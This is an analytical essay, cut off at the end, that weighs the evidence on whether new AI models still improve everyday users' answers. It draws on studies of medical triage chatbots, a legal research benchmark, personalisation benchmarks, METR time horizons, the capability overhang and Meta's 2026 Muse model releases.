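In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenario directly. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group.

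GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when working alone, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Even when it did name one, participants often left it out of their final answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

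The models in that experiment date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but that doesn't guarantee better advice. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real cases from an online community where people had described their symptoms. Each model assessed every case ten times, choosing whether the person needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or no doctor at all. The best model, o1-mini from 2024, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

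GPT-3.5 Turbo got 247 of its 450 answers wrong (55%). The reasoning model o4-mini-high got 140 wrong (31%), but GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 217 wrong (48%). All but one of GPT-5.2's errors were too cautious. Since 130 of the answers concerned people who needed no doctor, at least 86 of the errors must have recommended emergency care to someone who only needed an appointment. A program that always recommended an appointment would have been right 67% of the time.

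Too much caution is usually safer than too little, and a set of 45 cases with only two emergencies can't show how often models miss one. ChatGPT Health, the consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, was often not cautious enough. Across 960 answers to cases written by clinicians, it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The service recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to get checked within a day or two.

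Results with real patients are more encouraging. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) covered 100 patients of a Boston clinic who described their symptoms to Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, before an urgent appointment. AMIE's list of possible conditions included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Doctors who didn't know the source of each list rated AMIE's about as highly as the clinic staff's, but found the staff's treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The study had no control group and excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, and a doctor supervised every chat.

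AMIE probably did better than the chatbots in Bean's experiment partly because it led the conversation. It asked questions, checked its summary with the patient and only then suggested a diagnosis. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of guidance more directly in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, which was run in the Google Health app. They gave 802 adults either a plain chatbot or an agent that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Both ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the agent's sessions and 50.6% of the plain chatbot's. So better instructions alone can considerably improve how a health chatbot performs, without a new model.

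Helping clinicians does not always help their patients either. In 16 Kenyan clinics, a tool called AI Consult checked the notes of half the clinical officers, whose role is similar to a nurse practitioner's. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports better decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD. With so few failures, the trial would have had trouble detecting a benefit from even a very good tool. The tool ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), so the trial cannot show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

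*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with 46 doctors, in which a model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. As models improve, they should give bad advice less often, but doctors may also become less inclined to question it.

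These studies show that a higher benchmark score may not help a patient. None of them compared successive model generations on real patients, so they don't show how much recent models have improved care.

### Legal research that has to be completely right

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can answer legal questions completely. A mostly correct answer can still be useless, because a lawyer who misses one exception may give a client the wrong advice. Fifteen practising American lawyers contributed 413 research questions, each with a model answer and a list of points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. The thirteen AI models tested, all released between February and June 2026, could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it contained every required point and its sources checked out.

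Claude Opus 4.8 came first, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. GPT-5.5 followed with 40.0%, and the weakest model got 12.6%. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%.

The two scores for Opus 4.8 are more consistent than they look. If a model had an independent 91% chance of getting each of nine points right, it would get all nine right 43% of the time (0.91⁹ ≈ 0.43). At 95% per point, it would get all nine right 63% of the time. A small gain in average quality can therefore matter a lot to a lawyer who needs a complete answer.

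Many of the failures were serious. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important points, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% contained everything required but cited a link that was invalid or didn't lead to the claimed source. The model GPT-5.4 marked the answers, but its marks matched the majority view of three lawyers about as often as individual lawyers' marks did.

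Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once, at a single point in its development, so their test offers only a few hints about progress. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 30.8% fully right, compared with 20.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 got 31.2%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, GLM-5.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger models have appeared since June, including GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the head of applied research at Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, called Astra "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in complex legal work, but he gave no scores, and OpenAI chose the quotation.

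Invented citations have been harder to reduce. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of false citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Specialised legal research tools, some advertised as free of such errors, gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries in an earlier evaluation.

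The problem is also severe outside the United States. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts checked essays that models wrote for the exam and found that 66.9% of the court decisions cited and 14.8% of the laws cited were false or misdescribed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made more of these errors than the other models tested. Giving the models the text of the relevant laws reduced the errors.

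Search helps for the same reason. Without it, Opus 4.8 got only 8.7% of Legal Research Bench questions fully right. Much of the recent progress in legal research may therefore come from models getting better at finding and reading sources. That is still a gain in a specialised task, even if models do no better on legal questions without search.

Few studies compare models with lawyers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes an experiment in which sixteen American law professors, who did not know who wrote each answer, preferred models' short answers to their peers'. The result is impressive for brief answers, but it is a single comparison, and Legal Research Bench did not test lawyers under the same conditions as the models. The clearest improvement between model generations in law is still GPT-4's large gain on the simulated bar exam in 2023. Models have probably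 improved at legal research since then, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the gains are still as large as Bosworth believed.

### What a chatbot remembers

A personalised chatbot saves facts from earlier conversations, looks up those that seem relevant to a new question, and passes them to the model. This can change its answers without any change to the model. For example, if a vegetarian with no oven asks what to cook tonight, a chatbot without memory might suggest roast chicken, while one that has saved those facts might suggest a lentil curry.

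Personalisation can fail at several steps. *AlpsBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, separately tests whether a system picks out personal information, keeps it up to date, finds it again and uses it. A chatbot might never save the fact that a user has stopped eating meat, or it might save that fact and still suggest chicken.

Other benchmarks test particular skills. LoCoMo tests memory over very long conversations, PrefEval tests whether a model follows preferences the user has mentioned, and PersonaMem tests whether it can pick the reply that best suits a user whose tastes change over time, as *Beyond Similarity* (2026) explains. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduced Memora, which also tests whether a system drops outdated information. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) identifies preferences that the user only implies as the difficult part. For example,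 a person may keep asking for shorter answers without ever saying that they dislike long ones.

Models have recently become much better at pure recall. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight similar requests hidden in a very long conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3% on the longest conversations, which run from 512,000 to a million tokens. If recall is what holds personalisation back, this is the kind of large step Bosworth had in mind.

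*PERMA* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that personalisation is still improving quickly. It criticises earlier memory tests for mainly checking whether a model can find and reason over old information, rather than how it gradually works out a person's preferences and applies them. For example, a chatbot could remember every meal someone has mentioned without realising that they hate cooking.

Most of these benchmarks are also too new to show change over several model generations. Memora compared six memory systems using the same small 2024 model, GPT-4o mini, to write all the answers, so that comparison doesn't show progress between models. This leaves Bosworth's claim about personalisation with the least public evidence of the three.

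There is better evidence that personal context is useful. In Tan's study, the agent asked about the patient's symptoms, history and reasons for the visit. Clinicians found that its suggestions fitted the patient's situation in 98.9% of sessions, compared with 90.4% for the plain chatbot. Both again used the same model. If personalisation is improving quickly, much of the improvement may come from the products around the models.

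### Ordinary people ask these questions too

Everyday users ask chatbots about rashes and rental deposits as well as recipes, so fast progress in health and law would help them too and weaken Bosworth's contrast.

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). That was roughly a quarter of its weekly users in mid-2026. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in May 2026, and doctors rated its answers above those of older models and above answers written by other doctors. Over two months, the share of ChatGPT's health answers that automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71%. OpenAI did not give the starting share, and its monitors may miss errors, but a fall of that size on real questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that big improvements for everyday users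 are over.

AI offers ordinary people less in law. The models in Legal Research Bench averaged 14.9% fully correct answers on family law, the lowest of the eight areas tested, and the best model reached 24.4%. Divorce and custody are among the main reasons people need legal advice. The benchmark's questions came from lawyers, who know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues, plausibly but without measuring it, that people without a lawyer may get even more false answers, because they describe their problems vaguely and a model may accept their mistaken assumptions.

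Bosworth's contrast can still hold despite this objection if it is about what people notice. A given person seldom asks a health or legal question where a better model would make a real difference. Suppose someone asks one a month, and a new model cuts the rate of serious errors from 20% to 10%. Over a year, they would get about one bad answer instead of two or three, and might never find out which answers were bad. They could easily ask a chatbot a thousand other things in that year.

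Research on patients supports the second half of this reply. In Tan's study, clinicians' ratings of a session did not correlate significantly with the patient's own. In Bean's experiment, 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers, so participants did little better than if they had copied down every suggestion. People who can't tell which suggestions are good will also have trouble noticing when a model is slightly better.

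Still, patients can notice differences in quality. Those who used Tan's guided agent were more likely to be satisfied than those who used the plain chatbot (74.0% against 62.0%) and more likely to feel prepared for their appointment (73.8% against 57.0%). People may notice differences in how a chatbot conducts a conversation more easily than differences in how often it is right.

The reply also defends only a claim about users' impressions. Someone who gets to hospital in time because a chatbot recognised an emergency benefits more than they would from a year of better recipes, even if they would not have noticed an older model's failure. The reply does not work for personalisation at all, because memory can improve answers to plain questions that people ask all the time and can judge for themselves.

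## Are ordinary users missing improvements that already exist?

Many of the gains since 2024 came in paid plans, in reasoning models that users may have to select, and in agents that work outside the usual chat window. Everyday users may therefore see little progress because they rarely use the models that have improved most. If so, a company could give them a large improvement by putting its best existing models into the products they already use.

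The gap between what available models can do and what people use them for is called capability overhang. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) brought the term a good deal of publicity when it came out on 21 January, the day Bosworth briefed reporters in Davos. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that countries slow to use AI could fall behind in ways that would be hard to reverse. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the gap closed. Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, predicted that the leader in AI would be whichever company turned research into "undeniably useful" products.

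### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI estimated how deeply people use ChatGPT by counting reasoning tokens, the word fragments a model produces while it works through a problem before answering. Among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, a power user (someone at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

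All Plus subscribers can use the same reasoning models, so price doesn't explain the gap in how much they use them. But heavier use doesn't necessarily bring more benefit. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg gains nothing from a minute of reasoning. The 95th percentile is also far above the median for almost anything people do in unequal amounts, such as phoning or jogging. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI equates using more reasoning with being more productive, and that the extra use would mainly benefit OpenAI.

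The company also gave figures for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy. Among its active users, 14% had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis and 12% had never used search. So most people with full access had tried each feature at least once.

### Who pays, and what free users get

The complaint about free versions dates back to at least December 2023, when Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote that almost everyone in his audiences raised a hand when he asked who had used free ChatGPT, but almost no one did for GPT-4. He suspected that most people were unimpressed by AI because OpenAI had made the "bad" version free (quoted in Willison, 2023).

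Free users were then a model generation behind. That part of the gap has narrowed, because they got GPT-5 the day it was released.

Few people pay for AI even now. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that PNC Bank found in its card data that about 2% of American households pay for an AI subscription, roughly 155% more than a year earlier. Bank of America found a share of about 3% among its own customers in March 2026, and *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reported the same share for NPR in June. In a Pew survey of 5,119 Americans, 49% of adults had used a chatbot. Card data may miss plans that people buy through an app store or get from an employer, but those plans could hardly explain the difference between 2% to 3% of households and half of all adults.

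The low rate of payment could mean that people haven't tried better models and don't know what they are missing, or that their free answers are already good enough that they have no reason to pay for better ones. In PNC's data, the average subscription lasts seven months. That might mean that many people try a paid plan and give up on it, or just that many subscribers are new.

A better test would be to show people the leading models for free and see whether they notice the improvements. Arena does roughly this by letting visitors vote on leading models regardless of which ones they pay for. In those votes, several successive 2026 versions were nearly tied. Earlier access to each new top model would therefore do little to improve the answers most people get to ordinary prompts.

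But free users may be using a model much weaker than the previous best one. In Google's test of easy questions, the weakest models were far less consistent than the best, so anyone using one is missing improvements that already exist, even on simple requests.

### Was GPT-5 a giant leap for normal people?

In August 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford made almost the opposite claim to Bosworth's. In *GPT-5*, he called the new model a small step for intelligence but "a giant leap for normal people".

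His evidence that the step was small came from tests and specialists. GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on a coding benchmark. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, did not find it noticeably better at mathematics. GPT-5's result on METR's programming tasks was close to the two hours and 54 minutes that Wildeford had predicted from past trends.

The large improvement was in the model ordinary people received. Wildeford counted 12 to 14 million paying users among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, so about 98% used it for free. These free users got a stronger model that answered faster and made up fewer facts. They also no longer had to know the difference between "4o" and "o4", because the router chose a model for them.

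Bosworth and Wildeford can both be right, because a chatbot can become much more pleasant to use while the recipes it gives stay about the same. Wildeford agreed that models were already smart enough for many uses, but thought that speed, cost and reliability held people back more. Bosworth, according to The Decoder, was talking about how much answers improve between model generations.

Wildeford offered no measurements of what ordinary users noticed, and one of his own arguments makes the giant leap harder to believe. He dismissed LMArena votes because typical voters can't tell a good model from a great one, like people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. If so, a better model alone would not have felt like a giant leap to them. He could reply that anyone can notice a faster answer or a shorter menu. But many people disliked the change when it came, and he acknowledged that free users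 eventually dropped to a smaller "mini" model and apparently got no extended reasoning.

### Reasoning that most people don't use

The router was supposed to give people reasoning without their asking for it, and more people did start using reasoning models. Three days after the launch, Altman posted on X that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

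Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users used reasoning, the main technical advance of the previous year, on any given day. This strongly supports the idea that people were missing an improvement that already existed. Even after the launch, about three-quarters of Plus subscribers did not use reasoning on a given day, although some of them may have asked nothing that needed it.

The improvements they missed would probably have helped less with everyday queries than with difficult ones, judging by LMArena's comparison of general and expert prompts. Wildeford found that GPT-5's writing got worse when it reasoned for longer. The quick model may be better for writing a birthday message, though reasoning would probably help someone compare two mortgages.

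### Agents and the gains that few people see

The largest improvements are in tasks that an agent carries out over many steps. METR, the research organisation that estimated task lengths for GPT-4 and GPT-5, calls its measure a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

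P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are for humans, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't succeed half the time on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

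In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled professional, on a new set of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Someone who used a chatbot only for recipes during those 20 months would have seen almost none of this change.

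The exact number of hours is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed out that METR's early 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anywhere from about 12 to 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rapid growth is much more certain than the current level.

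The same multiple can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for them. A model that could do the shorter ones could soon do the longer ones too. The 27-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 began at five minutes, so it included part of this range and overstates the increase in difficulty. The rise from one hour to 27 hours was entirely above that range.

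Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticising projections more than METR's own measurements, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that an agent will do three days of any given person's work.

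METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

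Many everyday requests, such as a funny toast or a tactful letter of condolence, belong in that group. Most of the gains in METR's chart are therefore in other work, not in everyday answers that people have overlooked. This is close to what Bosworth said.

Everyday users could still benefit if they gave AI longer tasks, such as planning a family holiday or sorting a year of receipts. But in August 2025 Wildeford found progress on agents that book flights or manage a budget "underwhelming". Only about half of American adults had ever used a chatbot by 2026, so almost certainly only a minority had used an agent. Agents also seem to have been spreading unevenly. In OpenAI's usage data, people in leading countries used advanced tools such as Codex, Agent and data analysis two to four times as much as people in a typical country, while use of voice, image generation and search differed much less.

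### Two warnings to casual users

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued in an essay that ordinary users were not seeing AI's progress. The essay had 65 million views on X within two days, according to *“Something Big Is Happening” Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

In *Something big is happening in AI* (a shorter version for Fortune), Shumer (2026) wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find it finished. He thought most people missed this progress because they used free versions, which he said were "over a year behind" the paid ones. He compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He advised paying $20 a month, selecting the strongest model and giving it real work, such as a whole contract.

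Shumer was right that many people judged AI by weak models. But "over a year" is too strong for ordinary text chat, since free users had been able to use GPT-5 for six months when he wrote. He also argued that if AI "even kind of works" at a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Invented legal citations are a counterexample, since they did not become steadily rarer as ChatGPT's models improved. The Substack reply that counted his views accepted some of his facts but called his large conclusions questionable. Shumer runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, and he invited the essay's readers to follow his model tests on X.

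Bosworth told people not to use AI just for "quick questions", because they would then wonder what the fuss was about. His warning applied to paying users too. If subscribers who ask quick questions can't see the gains, the free plan isn't the main reason everyday queries seem to have stopped improving.

Karpathy made this distinction more carefully in April. In a post preserved on Thread Reader, he wrote that many people had tried free ChatGPT the year before and let it shape their views "a little too much". They laughed at viral videos of its voice mode failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there. Meanwhile, professionals who paid for the best agents could watch one spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base. He thought the two groups were talking past each other.

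Karpathy therefore accepted the capability overhang as only part of the explanation, since he also thought typical queries had improved least even for people on the most expensive plan. The car-wash question supports this second point better than the first. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes a later remark in which Karpathy complained that even Claude Opus 4.7, then a state-of-the-art model, told him to walk, so paying had not fixed the error.

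The trick question in Karpathy's example became famous because models fail it, so it isn't typical of what people ask. Still, the example shows that a model can improve enormously at programming and keep making a foolish mistake that anyone can spot.

### What everyone could see in 2026

Images are the best-documented change for ordinary users. The share of ChatGPT messages that involve images and other media more than quadrupled in just over two years, though much of that growth came before OpenAI's new image version in April. For a parent, newly being able to make a usable party invitation is a bigger improvement than getting a slightly better recipe.

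ChatGPT's health answers also improved for people who had no subscription and hadn't changed how they used it, though few of them would have noticed.

Agents reached some of the public through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Karpathy relayed a suggestion that it drew so much attention because it gave a large group of non-technical people, who had known AI only as the ChatGPT website, their first experience of the latest agents. He gave no user numbers, so the example suggests that agents can impress ordinary people but doesn't show how many have adopted one.

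In the spring, Willison responded to Karpathy's post by pointing out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model than its text chat. He noted that people may expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. When asked, voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. That date fits the GPT-4o era, though a model's answer about itself is not conclusive.

These changes count against the forecast in The Decoder's headline that big leaps for everyday users "may be over". Image-making was already a common use by the autumn, and because its voice mode was outdated, OpenAI had an easy way to improve spoken answers to the questions Bosworth had in mind. The changes count less against the observation in the article, because none of them shows that a leading text model's answer to a plain question improved as much in 2026 as it had in earlier years.

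## What did Meta do next, and is the spending paying off?

Meta released its first new language model on 8 April 2026, eleven weeks after Davos, and promoted it for health, shopping and photos more than for raw intelligence. It released cheaper models in the summer and a much stronger one in October. By then more than 10 million people had set up Muse, Meta's new agent, which shops and runs errands for users. But advertising still brought in nearly all of Meta's revenue, and in the third quarter the company spent more on data centres and other equipment than its business generated in cash.

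### Muse Spark, a small model for a large public

Meta put Muse Spark straight into its Meta AI app and website. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as "small and fast by design", and many of the uses it suggested were everyday tasks. Someone could photograph an airport snack shelf and ask which snacks had the most protein. A family planning a Florida trip could have one agent draft the itinerary while another compared Orlando with the Keys and a third looked for things to do with children. Meta AI could also suggest clothes and gifts, using ideas from creators and brands that people followed on Meta's apps.

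In the technical version of the announcement, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reported that over 1,000 physicians had helped it prepare training data on health. Health and personalisation were two of the three areas in which Bosworth had reportedly still seen significant gains. Meta also acknowledged "current performance gaps" in coding and in long tasks for agents. A day later, Karpathy named programming as one of the fields with the most striking recent progress, so Muse Spark was behind in a field where its rivals were improving quickly.

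It could still handle hard questions. Meta reported that it scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, when several agents reasoned in parallel. Meta also calculated that its new training method could match Llama 4 Maverick's performance with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Meta wanted to offer reasoning to billions of people, so it trained Muse Spark to keep its reasoning short. Training rewarded correct answers but penalized time spent thinking. For example, if a correct answer earned 10 points and lost one for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, an answer that took 6,000 tokens would earn 4 points, and one that took 2,000 would earn 8. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

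Unlike Llama, Muse Spark was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a "clean break" from Meta's earlier work.

In May, Meta began bringing the model to its glasses, WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads. Zuckerberg told investors in October that the average time people spent with Meta AI had doubled since the new models arrived in April, according to an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). But Meta had also added voice conversations, shopping tools and new places to open the assistant, so the model may explain only part of the increase.

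### Cheaper models, then a stronger one

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* promised large gains in coding and in using tools and computers, and an advance on the "performance-efficiency frontier", meaning more ability for a given cost. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta claimed the model beat Google's latest Gemini on coding and reasoning benchmarks.

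Meta followed with Muse Glimmer on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and can run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta made it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, and released it under an open licence. People who run it on their own computers can keep their data private and avoid paying for each request. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside the launch.

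Reactions were mixed. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described Meta's AI strategy as struggling. In Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, an investment strategist argued that a model can succeed without being the best or most expensive. But a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs.

In October, Meta made intelligence its main selling point. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two versions of what the company called its most capable model and claimed leading results for agents, memory and coding. Meta also tested the model on law, finance and health, and cited help with understanding a lease as an everyday use. In November it emphasized price again with Muse Ember, a model intended for the repetitive work inside agents. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Ember matched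 the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Main selling points |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Speed, health, photos, shopping and personal context |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Agents, coding and efficiency |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Free to download, private and cheap to run |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Intelligence, memory and long tasks |
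| Muse Ember | 9 November | Price |

Arena, which ranks models by blind votes on prompts its visitors type, provides an outside check on this progress. In its November ranking, Meta had nearly caught up with the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Muse Wonder was 15 points behind and would be expected to win about 48% of votes between the two. Meta's older model, Muse Spark 1.2, was also close, at 34 points behind and an expected share of about 45%.

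Meta's tests of Muse Wonder are relevant to Newport's theory that post-training brings narrower gains than a larger main training run. The company compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full, the version for subscribers to its coding tool, on tasks that post-training had targeted and on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than its score on the targeted ones would have predicted, which Meta credited to the larger base model. If that is right, bigger models could still help people with everyday requests that no company had prepared for. But the untargeted tasks may not resemble everyday requests, and Meta had a commercial interest in promoting its new, larger model.

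### Ten million people try an agent

The Muse agent became available in the United States and Canada in late summer. It can connect to a person's email and calendar. Shopping quickly became its most common use. Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) that demand forced Meta to ask Stripe, a payments company, for higher credit limits.

On the October call, Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day. That would be roughly 2.5 million people, compared with the 3.64 billion who use at least one of Meta's apps daily (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Still, Muse was less than three months old and available in only two countries. Zuckerberg also said that people were more than twice as likely to keep using Muse as they had been to keep using Threads, Meta's text-based social network,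 soon after Threads launched.

He added that Muse Wonder had improved Muse's answers and made people use it more and stay longer. If so, consumers respond to a more intelligent model, which is evidence against the view that everyday users gain little from one. But Meta had launched Muse Wonder only nine days before the call and planned to offer it in Muse to subscribers first. Unless Meta ran a controlled comparison, usage may have looked higher because the keenest users were the ones who had the model. The gains may also have come from tasks with many steps, where Bosworth would expect a stronger model to help.

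### Bosworth's fuller explanation

Bosworth explained his view of everyday AI at length in July, on the Big Technology Podcast. *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026) is a text of the interview edited for length and clarity. A second text with time stamps, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), is condensed and sometimes attributes Bosworth's words to the host. Neither is word for word, but both contain the same main statements, including his remark that "human tasks don't have infinite intelligence demands". That wording is much better documented than anything he reportedly said about GPT-4 and GPT-5.

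Bosworth expected the raw intelligence of models to keep growing. "I really believe in scaling laws," he said, referring to how predictably models improve as companies train them with more computing power. But he thought ordinary intelligence was enough for many tasks, so companies would combine an expensive model for the hardest work with cheaper, faster ones for everything else.

Suppose an expensive model costs 10 cents per request and a cheap one costs 1 cent, and the cheap one is good enough for 95 requests out of 100. Sending all 100 to the expensive model costs $10. Sending it only the five hard requests, and the rest to the cheap model, costs $1.45. By November Meta had both kinds of model, with Muse Wonder for difficult work and Muse Ember for routine steps.

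Bosworth also predicted that consumers would soon stop caring whether they were using version "4.7 or 4.8", just as they don't care which database a website runs on. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some users do care which model they use, though they may have missed its personality rather than its version number. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that personality matters a lot.

He blamed the slow spread of consumer AI mainly on products. He said people already manage their lives without AI, and that using it means changing their habits for something still "too fussy". He had built an agent for himself and his wife in a WhatsApp chat, but she never used it. She asked him to do things instead, and he passed her requests on to the agent.

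ChatGPT's history gives this explanation some support, since far more people used reasoning models once a router could choose one for them. But a product can also be hard to use because its model is weak. Bosworth complained that agents "drift over time", and a more reliable model would presumably need less correction. He accepted that good consumer products require great models, but argued that great models were not enough.

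### Had he changed his mind since January?

His July remarks explain his January view more than they contradict it. In Davos, he reportedly said that each model generation adds less to everyday queries. In July, he said that many human tasks need only a limited amount of intelligence, which would be one reason for the gains to shrink. He still expected models to improve overall.

In January, Bosworth told Reuters that models could handle the questions families ask every day. Six months later, he said that consumer AI did not create enough value for people to make it part of daily life. The two statements are compatible, because a chatbot can answer a question about school holidays without booking the trip, but the second time he sounded less satisfied with what everyday users already had.

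His new emphasis also suited Meta. When he told Kantrowitz that "the model itself isn't the value", Meta had no leading model and was renting models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Once Meta had Muse Wonder, Zuckerberg told investors that more intelligent models would keep making Muse better. The two claims can both be true, but each man stressed what Meta could offer at the time.

If Meta can rent models and consumers don't care which one they get, it isn't clear why Meta should spend money building its own. Bosworth answered that a company with its own competitive model doesn't depend on its rivals and can bargain for lower prices. That is a good reason to have a model, but it doesn't show how much one is worth.

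### Railways, fibre and 30 years

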